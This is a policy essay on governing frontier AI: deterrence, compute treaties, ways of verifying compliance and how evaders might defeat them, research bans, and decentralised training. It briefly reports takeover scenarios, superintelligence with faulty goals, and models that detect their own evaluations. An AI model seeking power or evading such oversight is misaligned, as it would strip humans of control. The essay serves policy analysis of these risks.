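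Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, had earlier predicted a competitive economy not too different from today's instead of a single AI that takes over the world. One reason given in the discussion under the article was that a million fast AI systems might design a rocket much sooner than human engineers could, but someone would still have to build and test it. Another was that much useful knowledge is scattered among companies and workers, some of whom could not put it into words. One reader replied that engineers build new skyscrapers without several failed prototypes, so good models of the world can replace many experiments. An AI seeking power could still run physical tests, as long as it completed enough of them before people could respond.

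The arrival of superintelligence next year would not refute this objection, so it is harder to test than a forecast. The best evidence against it would be AI achieving major results in engineering or biology with very few experiments. Brilliant mathematical proofs would be weak evidence, because an AI can do mathematics without waiting for physical experiments.

Sceptics of superintelligence do not necessarily want to leave AI companies alone. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) says nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible. He thinks pursuing them can do damage anyway.

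### Stronger defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more worried about superintelligence than Lee or Narayanan. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. Governments, companies and volunteers would speed up work on technologies that help people protect themselves, especially those that don't need a powerful central authority. They might clean the air in public buildings to stop infections from spreading, write software that can be proved secure mathematically, or build better tools for checking claims online. These measures would make attacks less damaging, whoever launches them and whether or not they involve AI.

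Buterin later used this idea to criticise *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the scenario, the attacker has far more advanced technology, while human defences remain much as they are now. Buterin argued that a world able to make such weapons would probably also be much better at detecting and blocking them.

Computer security provides some support for this case. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have found software flaws far faster than unaided people for years, and that anyone can download many of them. Defenders still benefited, partly because they had better access to the systems under test. Kapoor and Narayanan now favour funding similar testing at hospitals, schools and power companies, and screening orders for synthetic DNA to make biological attacks harder, but they concede that governments have done little of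 this work so far. Testing also helps only if the flaws are fixed, and the organisations with the least money and staff tend to be the slowest to fix them.

MIRI replies that some technologies favour attack. Defenders may have to protect every city, while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Timing can also favour the attacker. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but Western regulators did not authorise a fully tested vaccine until that December, by which time the disease had killed more than a million people. A designer of pathogens could release several at once. Cleaner air would slow all of them, so defence would still help, but nobody has shown that it would keep up in every field.

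MIRI's more basic objection is that it expects any superintelligence built with present methods to have faulty goals. If so, the most powerful defensive systems could be part of the threat, and giving them to more people would not help.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin first proposed legal liability for those who develop, deploy or use harmful AI. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would go further and support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military, signed an approval each week. Each approval would cover either every chip or none, so the signatories could not shut down their enemies' chips and keep their own running. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

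The exemption matters, because a cut of this size would not stop training if the remaining chips were in one place. A 90% cut to the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, as counted in May 2026, would leave 2 million, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Even after a 99% cut, the remaining 200,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. Buterin's design largely avoids this problem by switching off the data centres and leaving mostly small, scattered machines.

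Buterin's proposal is therefore a temporary global control on compute. It would need international bodies, special chips and the cooperation of the main manufacturers before the emergency began. He differs from MIRI mainly on when to restrict compute and for how long. Evidence that liability and defensive technology were falling behind would bring him closer to MIRI's position.

### A national lead

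Supporters of an American lead think the greatest danger is that an authoritarian government develops advanced AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). If the United States were only a couple of months ahead of China, it would have to rush. A comfortable lead would let it use part of that lead, perhaps six months, for safety research at the most dangerous stage. A treaty that held back both countries might eliminate this advantage, particularly if China cheated.

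America has roughly seven times as much computing power as China, according to Epoch AI's figures. That advantage is more durable than a better model, which a spy could copy. Advocates would protect it mainly through export controls on chips, and also by guarding laboratories against theft.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei described an "entente" of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, deny chips to adversaries and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. The American government, which openly opposes global rules for AI, adopted part of this approach in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan promotes exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries so that they do not come to depend on Chinese systems.

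Exporting chips can undermine export controls. A data centre in a friendly country gives that country a reason to stay friendly, but smugglers or foreign engineers may gain access to the chips. Supporters of American leadership disagree even about selling to China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Those who favoured the sale thought it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while supporters of strict controls thought it gave away America's lead.

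The argument depends on the leader being far enough ahead to have time for safety work. Kokotajlo's objection to Plan C, that the present lead is probably too short, applies here too. A large advantage in chips could lengthen the lead, but it could also speed up American development and bring the dangerous stage closer. Also, nothing obliges the leader to stop and do the safety work when the time comes, especially if several American companies are racing each other.

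Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei rules out an eventual agreement. Both imagine the leading side offering its rivals a share of the benefits once those rivals see that they cannot win, but they want to avoid bargaining before then. Reliable inspections would remove much of the fear that China would cheat, and proof that no plausible lead would give safety research nearly enough time would undermine the strategy of getting ahead first. Advocates who think an authoritarian victory would be as bad as extinction would need especially strong evidence on both points to change their minds.

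### Deterrence without a treaty

A rival might try to stop the United States from pulling ahead in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this threat could restrain all sides. The paper, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

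Suppose the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence. From Beijing, success would look like permanent American dominance, while failure might mean an uncontrolled AI that endangered China too. China would therefore have reason to stop the programme in either case. It would also have the means, because large data centres cannot move and need enormous supplies of electricity and cooling. It could escalate in steps:

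- spying on the project to learn how far it had got
- secretly corrupting its training runs
- openly attacking its data centres or power stations through computer networks
- bombing the data centres

American leaders who foresaw this would not start the programme, and the same reasoning would restrain China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this situation already exists without a signed agreement. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain their likely responses in advance and build data centres far from cities. They would also track AI chips to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, so their strategy still involves considerable control over hardware. In their strategy the threat largely replaces an agreement, whereas Plan A uses a similar threat to enforce one.

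The main objection to MAIM is that nobody knows what should trigger the sabotage. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable launch, but under MAIM a government has to act before its rival succeeds, while the evidence is still ambiguous. From outside, training a better coding assistant may look the same as training a system that can take over AI research. A government that attacked too early could start a war over an ordinary commercial product, and one that waited too long might destroy the data centre after the model had been copied elsewhere.

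Hendrycks and his co-authors are most concerned about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Narayanan drew almost the same line in September 2026, and both versions have the same weakness. If AI's contribution rises a little every month, no month stands out as the right time to attack, and a rival would need excellent spies to know how much people were still contributing.

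Uncertainty about what would provoke an attack can itself deter, since a cautious government will avoid anything that might. This works less well on companies that advance in small steps, each seemingly too minor to start a war. Deterrence also does little about a race in which both countries remain level. Neither would have an obvious moment to strike, because neither would be about to dominate the other, but both could still lose control of the AI systems they had built.

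The strategy works only while a bid for superintelligence remains visible and easy to damage. If developers could train it on a small cluster, or spread the work over many hidden sites, a rival would have nothing obvious to threaten. By the reasoning behind the strategy, the rival would then need another way to restrain the project. Sabotage that failed, or that was aimed at a harmless data centre, would be another reason to replace spying with agreed inspections.

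## Whether compliance could be checked

A government that agreed to halt or slow AI would want proof that its rivals were doing the same. Its inspectors would have to find out where the chips are, whether they are being used to train models or only to run them, how large each training run is, and whether anyone is doing banned research. Rules in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to report on their own models, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

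*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how that oversight might work for clusters of thousands of chips. Each country would declare its large clusters and what it had used them for. Inspectors would check that the declarations were true, that the declared work followed the rules, that the same chips had done nothing else, and that the country had no other large clusters. A cheater would exploit the weakest check, so perfect monitoring of known data centres would achieve little if nobody could find the hidden ones.

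The report sets out six approaches, which governments could combine so that one might catch what another missed.

| Approach | What it could show | Secrets it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code, data and model a chip used | Few if the features work; models and code if they fail | Basic versions on sale, probably too weak to stop a government |
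| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Models, training data and code | Early research |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus recomputation | Whether the declared work took place and explains the chips' total activity | Little from the sensors; models and data during recomputation | Early research, though the sensors could be simple |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | Whatever the employee passes on | Could start soon |
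| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Whatever slips out | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects, even without the other country's consent | Anything that spies obtain | In use |

### Features inside the chips

Many chips already have secure boot, a feature that lets them start only with approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of everything the chip did. A second feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties combine encrypted data for an agreed purpose without either seeing the other's data. An inspector could use it to run a safety test on a rival's model and learn only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

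Security features built into chips could leave the smallest margin of error because they record a chip's work directly. But the government under inspection would hold the chips and might spend years looking for a way around these features. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States would also have to trust security features designed by Huawei, and China would have to trust Nvidia's.

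### Devices outside the chips

Baker and colleagues propose instead to attach separate devices that both governments have examined. A network tap would copy samples of the data that chips send one another, and inspectors would look for anything that did not fit the declared work. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but engineers would have to redesign some of the fastest connections in computing to install them. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would reveal less. In either place the data would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so a tap could keep only samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

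Sensors that measure power use or temperature would reveal much less about a company's work. They would help inspectors estimate a site's total computing and judge whether the declared work accounted for nearly all of it. The estimate is difficult because AI chips may run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their theoretical maximum performance, depending on the task and how well the software is written.

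How much error is acceptable depends on the treaty. Suppose that inspectors could account for 95% of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s. The missing 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days at 40% of peak speed. Plan A could tolerate this error because it allows for secret projects a hundred times that size, but MIRI's draft could not unless inspectors had another way to find out what those chips had been doing.

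Telling training from inference is harder than it used to be. Chips in traditional training exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, and some prototype monitoring methods rely on this difference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that these methods would probably be ineffective now, because much of modern reinforcement learning consists of inference. MIRI also thinks indirect monitoring is hard to protect against a determined cheater, especially as algorithms improve, and wants more research on secure chips.

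### Checking a training run by repeating part of it

Inspectors could check a declared training run without repeating all of it or taking a copy of the model. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, divides it into 10,000 equal stretches, and saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the model's numbers, at the end of each. The developer gives the inspectors a short digital fingerprint of every checkpoint. The inspectors cannot reconstruct the model from the fingerprints, but if the developer later altered a checkpoint, it would no longer match its fingerprint.

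The inspectors pick 60 stretches of the training run at random. For each one, the developer loads the starting checkpoint, the training data and the code into a guarded cluster, which repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The cluster reports only whether the two match. The inspectors can trust the answer because they supply and guard the machines, and the developer can be confident that nobody has taken the model because it controls what leaves the building.

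If 5% of the stretches were false, a sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of missing them all. Repeating 60 of the 10,000 stretches would take 0.6% of the original computation, or about 17 days on 1,000 H100s.

The results will not always match exactly, because AI hardware can produce slightly different outputs for the same calculation. In the few experiments so far, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. More seriously, a developer might produce records that pass the test without having trained the model as it claimed. Researchers have proposed extra checks, such as requiring developers to train on their data in a random order they did not choose. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which a model often generates new data during training. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone may find attacks that no current check would catch.

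Inspectors also cannot discover an undeclared run by repeating samples of declared work. They would need the sensors, or people willing to tell them about it.

### Relying on people

Large AI projects employ many people who might report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting everyone who built and maintained the data centres. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could see some of what their employer had declared and would regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. In interviews, inspectors could ask many employees the same narrow questions and look for contradictions. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

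Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without anyone's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspections. Intelligence agencies can also be badly wrong, as the American and British agencies were about Iraq's weapons in 2003. A government may also withhold its evidence from others to protect its sources.

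These methods need little new technology, so they could be part of an agreement from the start. They would also strengthen the technical checks, since tampering with thousands of devices would require accomplices who might talk. But a small, loyal team under close surveillance could keep a secret, and it could accomplish more as AI takes over more of the research.

### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors could use much simpler equipment if they were able to see everything. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, question employees and examine the hardware. The article argues that governments could do this now, and that an unapproved training run would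 be very hard to hide from the inspectors.

This convincingly answers the claim that a slowdown must wait for years of research on verification. But it applies only to laboratories the inspectors know about. Inspections would also give each government a close view of its rival's methods and possibly its military projects.

The danger of inspectors learning companies' secrets depends on the agreement. Plan A would make companies publish their research, so inspectors would have fewer secrets to learn. Under the halt MIRI proposes, companies' unpublished methods would stay dangerous because a secret project could use them, so inspectors who learned those methods would become a risk.

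Monitoring devices could also be used for spying, or give a rival a way to sabotage a data centre. To prevent this, the two governments could use identical, simple designs, keep the devices off the internet and take random samples apart. Publishing the designs would let everyone look for faults, including people who wanted to exploit them, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details secret.

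IFP, an American think tank, describes another option, in which a trusted AI system would read a company's confidential files, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. This would be much more flexible than a fixed test and would reveal less than a human inspector, who might remember the files. But both governments would have to trust the AI, and the inspected company would have a strong reason to try to fool it.

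### Detecting banned research

A research ban is harder to check than a limit on training because research can need little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. MIRI's draft would let people own the equivalent of 16 H100s without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger models, so a secret researcher would eventually want a bigger cluster.

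Scher lists 28 measures without deciding which research a treaty should ban. Eight deal with secret projects, twelve with organisations that have declared themselves capable of banned research, and five with monitored chips. The remaining three would keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading, which is not verification in the usual sense.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help the most in finding secret projects. America's financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors might also obtain international search warrants or set up fake secret projects to see who applied to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the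 right to demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever used it. Strong inspection powers may therefore achieve little if governments are afraid to provoke one another.

Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would face closer supervision, since they have the skills and equipment to break the ban. AI tools would scan their code and flag suspicious experiments. Auditors could work on site full time, as government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance, submit papers for review before publication and use work computers that log their activity. Under the strictest rules, they would work in secure rooms without their phones.

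Inspectors could also examine the code for every large training run on monitored chips, looking for methods that did not exist before the ban. Researchers working in secret could still make discoveries on a small cluster, but they could not easily use those discoveries to build a large model in a legal data centre. If training and research had both stopped, an unexplained improvement in a company's models would be another warning sign, though not proof, because tests of AI are imprecise and models can increasingly detect them.

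Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI. The count could be as low as a few thousand if it covers only technical staff at the leading companies, or as high as tens of millions if it includes every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company. Roughly four million Americans hold security clearances, and many of them accept restrictions similar to those a research ban would impose. However, they chose jobs that involve state secrets, whereas a ban would restrict people who had previously been free to publish.

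Some of the measures are mild. A whistleblower channel does not affect people who have nothing to report, and automated tools could check code and show it to a person only if it looked suspicious. Search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors are far more intrusive, and Scher warns that governments could use such powers to suppress dissent or legitimate research. Some measures on the list may turn out to be undesirable.

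Most researchers would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even 1% could be dangerous if AI systems did the research, because a hidden data centre could run many copies of a capable model with very few staff. In that case, inspectors would have to monitor what models were doing on almost every cluster. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how well governments could verify a research ban.

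### What exists at the end of 2026

In August 2026 IFP estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification, even on an optimistic count, and found that most of the promising ideas had not yet become working prototypes. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of researcher Cankaya's draft design for monitoring activity inside a data centre, says many pieces of the design still need extensive work. Plan A assumes that engineers could have monitoring equipment ready in a year or two, which would take a far larger effort than anyone is making now.

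A full rack of the newest AI chips for experiments costs over $3 million. IFP wants government and industry to share test equipment and build a pilot data centre that outsiders can verify. It also proposes a contest in which teams would sign mock agreements about their clusters and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching others. The contest would provide much better evidence than any design on paper, because the equipment has to work against people trying to defeat it.

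Chip location checks are closer to everyday use. One method is to send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is often precise enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

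Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers prove where their chips are. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would make the tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has not given a date for the requirement. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 1% of the roughly 10 million Nvidia had shipped by late 2025.

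American law may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some means of showing whether smugglers had diverted them. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the annual defence bill now includes language from the act, though the bill had not become law by 9 December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that a March version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, so that owners have no time to move anything. A treaty would need more than this act, which covers only the location of exported chips, not their use.

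The chip industry has resisted such rules. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

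Nvidia's public position on smuggling has also changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was taking place, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). Nvidia has been much more hostile to features that would let someone disable a chip remotely. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that a built-in "kill switch" would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit.

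China shares that fear for its own reasons. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained features for tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia denied that it did. Devices that both governments had designed and could take apart would partly answer China's objection. But the location checks now before Congress are meant to enforce American export controls, and they may make Beijing more suspicious of any monitoring equipment an American company later offers.

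## Whether controls would spread to research and ordinary computers

Nearly all of these checks rely on dangerous AI needing thousands of specialised chips. As long as it does, a treaty can concentrate on a few chipmakers, cloud companies and laboratories and leave almost everyone else alone. If a university department's machines were enough, inspectors would have to visit universities, and if a gaming computer were enough, they would have to inspect homes. Much of the political argument about a global regime therefore depends on forecasts of how much computing power dangerous AI will need.

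In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules with American rules on prescription drugs such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms and occasional shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and nobody calls the system a police state. The American ban on cocaine, however, led to unannounced police raids and street searches. Controls on AI could resemble either system, depending on how small a dangerous AI project can be.

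### How quickly the hardware requirement is falling

MIRI assumes that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. This figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months.

If the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the most MIRI's draft allows, would take 10²² FLOP in about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). After that, anyone could train it without telling the authorities, because the draft's monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP. A single H100 can do that much computation in less than ten months.

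Regulators could lower the limits to keep up, but Scher and colleagues point out that the monitoring threshold would have to fall at the same rate. The draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would drop to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 (less than one chip) after three. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

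Most newer estimates are at least as high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists an estimate of about threefold a year from a study of open models and a 2025 guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that the requirement falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and that much of the gain may come from better training data. It also notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

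The highest figures are for catching up with models that already exist. Despite its title, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an expected factor of about 20 per year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 200. A hundredfold drop in the computing power needed would take more than six years at the bottom of that range and ten months at the top. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper thought the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests used to compare them.

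Catching up is easier than being first, because latecomers can copy published methods and train on a better model's answers. The high rates of catching up would matter most if a treaty came after someone had already built a dangerous model.

The best evidence against a rapid spread to small computers comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). To explain an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, the researchers removed recent improvements from a small model and measured how much extra computation it then needed to perform as well. Those improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain. With others from the research literature included, the total gain at small scale was still less than a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

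Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help large models more than small ones. One was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than an older design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models.

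If this pattern holds, today's frontier abilities may soon become much cheaper but still take a long time to reach home computers. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than current frontier models, and the results for larger scales are extrapolations. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

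A treaty would slow this progress. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) assumes that software would still improve by 50% a year under MIRI's agreement, because a complete stop is unrealistic. The table shows how much the rate matters.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Where the rate might apply | From 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | From 10²⁶ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
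| 1.5-fold | Under a treaty that restricts research, or at small scale | 11 years | 23 years |
| 3-fold | Long-run trend | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | High estimate of the present trend | 2 years | 4 years |
| 20-fold | Catching up with existing models | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |

### Why MIRI would restrict research

The simplest argument for restricting research is that slowing progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would give a treaty about seven more years before a model at the treaty's training limit could escape monitoring.

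Scher and colleagues also worry that the computation needed could drop suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Governments would have time to tighten the limits if the requirement fell steadily, but a sudden drop might come with little warning. They are particularly concerned about a method that makes much better use of inference or further training, since anyone could apply it to existing models.

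Their remaining worry is that someone will find a different way to build AI. People learn from far less data than today's systems do, which suggests that more efficient methods are possible. A method based on the wiring of the brain, or a revival of older approaches to AI, might need so little hardware that chip controls would miss it. The draft would therefore let officials extend the restrictions beyond machine learning if another approach looked likely to produce superintelligence.

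The evidence for steady improvement is strong, and the transformer shows that jumps can happen. An entirely different method is much more speculative, but it would be the hardest of the three to police because a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop it.

MIRI sees restrictions on research as a way to avoid controls on home computers. If governments restrict what a few thousand specialists work on now, they might not have to monitor millions of computers later.

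Plan A would only slow algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten says that stopping it entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown.

### Scientific freedom and the problem of definition

MIRI's proposed ban on publishing and teaching some research would apply even to scientists who did not intend to build anything. Scher and colleagues say that penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

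Democracies have restricted research before. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. It remains unclear whether this "born secret" rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A 1951 law lets American agencies bar inventors from publishing or using their inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography.

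The United States remained a democracy while it restricted nuclear weapons research and encryption, so a research ban does not have to lead to tyranny. But these precedents do not show that such a ban would work for AI. Until 1996 the United States controlled much encryption technology as a weapon, yet encryption now protects ordinary web browsing worldwide. Nuclear weapons research took place mostly in government laboratories, whereas companies, universities and hobbyists in many countries already know how to train AI models.

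Governments could also pay researchers to work on something else. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills abroad. A similar programme would threaten scientific freedom much less than criminal penalties would, but it would influence only researchers willing to take the money.

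Regulators would also struggle to define what was banned. MIRI's draft exempts work on particular applications, but general methods often begin as work on one application. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on machine translation, which a regulator could reasonably have considered harmless. Safety research would be hard to classify too, since reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, also made chatbots far more useful.

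The treaty's technical body would decide such cases and could change the definitions as the field developed. That flexibility is necessary, but it would give officials wide discretion over science and leave researchers unsure what they may study next year. Scher and colleagues hope the ban would have little effect on other sciences, but accept that it might have to be "somewhat broad within AI."

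A narrow ban on research could miss the next breakthrough like the transformer, while a broad one would stop a lot of harmless work. A ban could still be useful even if it only slowed progress. It would make more sense to start with methods for large-scale training, because the danger is clearest there and researchers eventually need equipment that inspectors can find. The case for banning speculative research on small computers is much weaker.

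### Training on scattered computers

A developer might also avoid controls by spreading a training run across many small sites. In decentralised training, groups of chips in different places work separately for a while and then combine their results over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models with about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents.

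Many people work on decentralised training because they think a few companies have too much control over AI, not because they want to hide anything. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes research meant to let "networks of smaller actors" train capable models on consumer hardware. MIRI's draft would restrict such research if it could lead to superintelligence outside monitored sites.

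Alexander says the largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Rahman puts the largest published run at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 0.1% of the estimate for Grok 4. A run of this size is much less of a concern for Plan A, which focuses mainly on the frontier, than for MIRI's draft, because it used almost half the computation the draft allows and 48 times the amount at which monitoring begins. Rahman, who works at MIRI, concludes that the draft's threshold for registering chips is too loose and that governments should tighten it. A tighter threshold would bring the controls closer to ordinary computer owners.

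Decentralised training is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training will catch up with the largest training runs this decade, because it would be difficult to gather enough computers. The largest volunteer computing project to date, Folding@home, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak it could have completed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about as much as it took to train GPT-4. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Decentralised training is also less efficient.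 By a rough extrapolation, a run spread over 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as one in a single data centre.

Folding@home and Bitcoin grew by recruiting strangers in public, which a banned project could not do. Decentralised training is therefore a bigger problem for laws that allow it and regulate only large data centres than for a treaty that bans it. Under such a treaty, the main threat would be a government or a rich company that could buy its own chips and keep its staff quiet.

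### Phones and home computers

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. He can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many devices, but not in secret. He also says nobody would lose a laptop or phone they already own, or need a licence to buy one.

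The plan has a fallback if rapid economic growth seems likely to raise production of consumer devices to about twice its present level. Governments could limit production with tradable permits, which would work like a tax. They could also require manufacturers to redesign consumer devices to use chips that cannot train AI, or combine the two by limiting only the chips that had not been redesigned. At current growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s.

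This fallback deals with the number of devices but not with better algorithms. If the computation needed for today's frontier model fell threefold a year, about one device in a thousand would be enough after four years, and about one in a million, or several thousand devices, after ten. A tax on new phones would not prevent that. The real fall would probably be slower, because Plan A tries to hold back algorithmic progress and small devices seem to benefit less from it. Even so, the plan's estimate will become less reassuring each year as algorithms improve.

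Redesigning chips is more promising. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some consumer graphics cards. It also warns that the trend could reverse, especially if such cards became the only ones manufacturers could sell in China.

Redesigning chips would put the burden on a few manufacturers, and nobody would have to inspect a home. But it would restrict what people could do with their own computers, and older devices would stay in use for years. A chip that could run AI models but not train them would also be difficult to make, because the calculations are similar. Some desktop graphics cards are already within about a factor of three of data-centre chips on most measures, so a treaty would have to say which cards count as AI chips.

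### What FLOP thresholds miss

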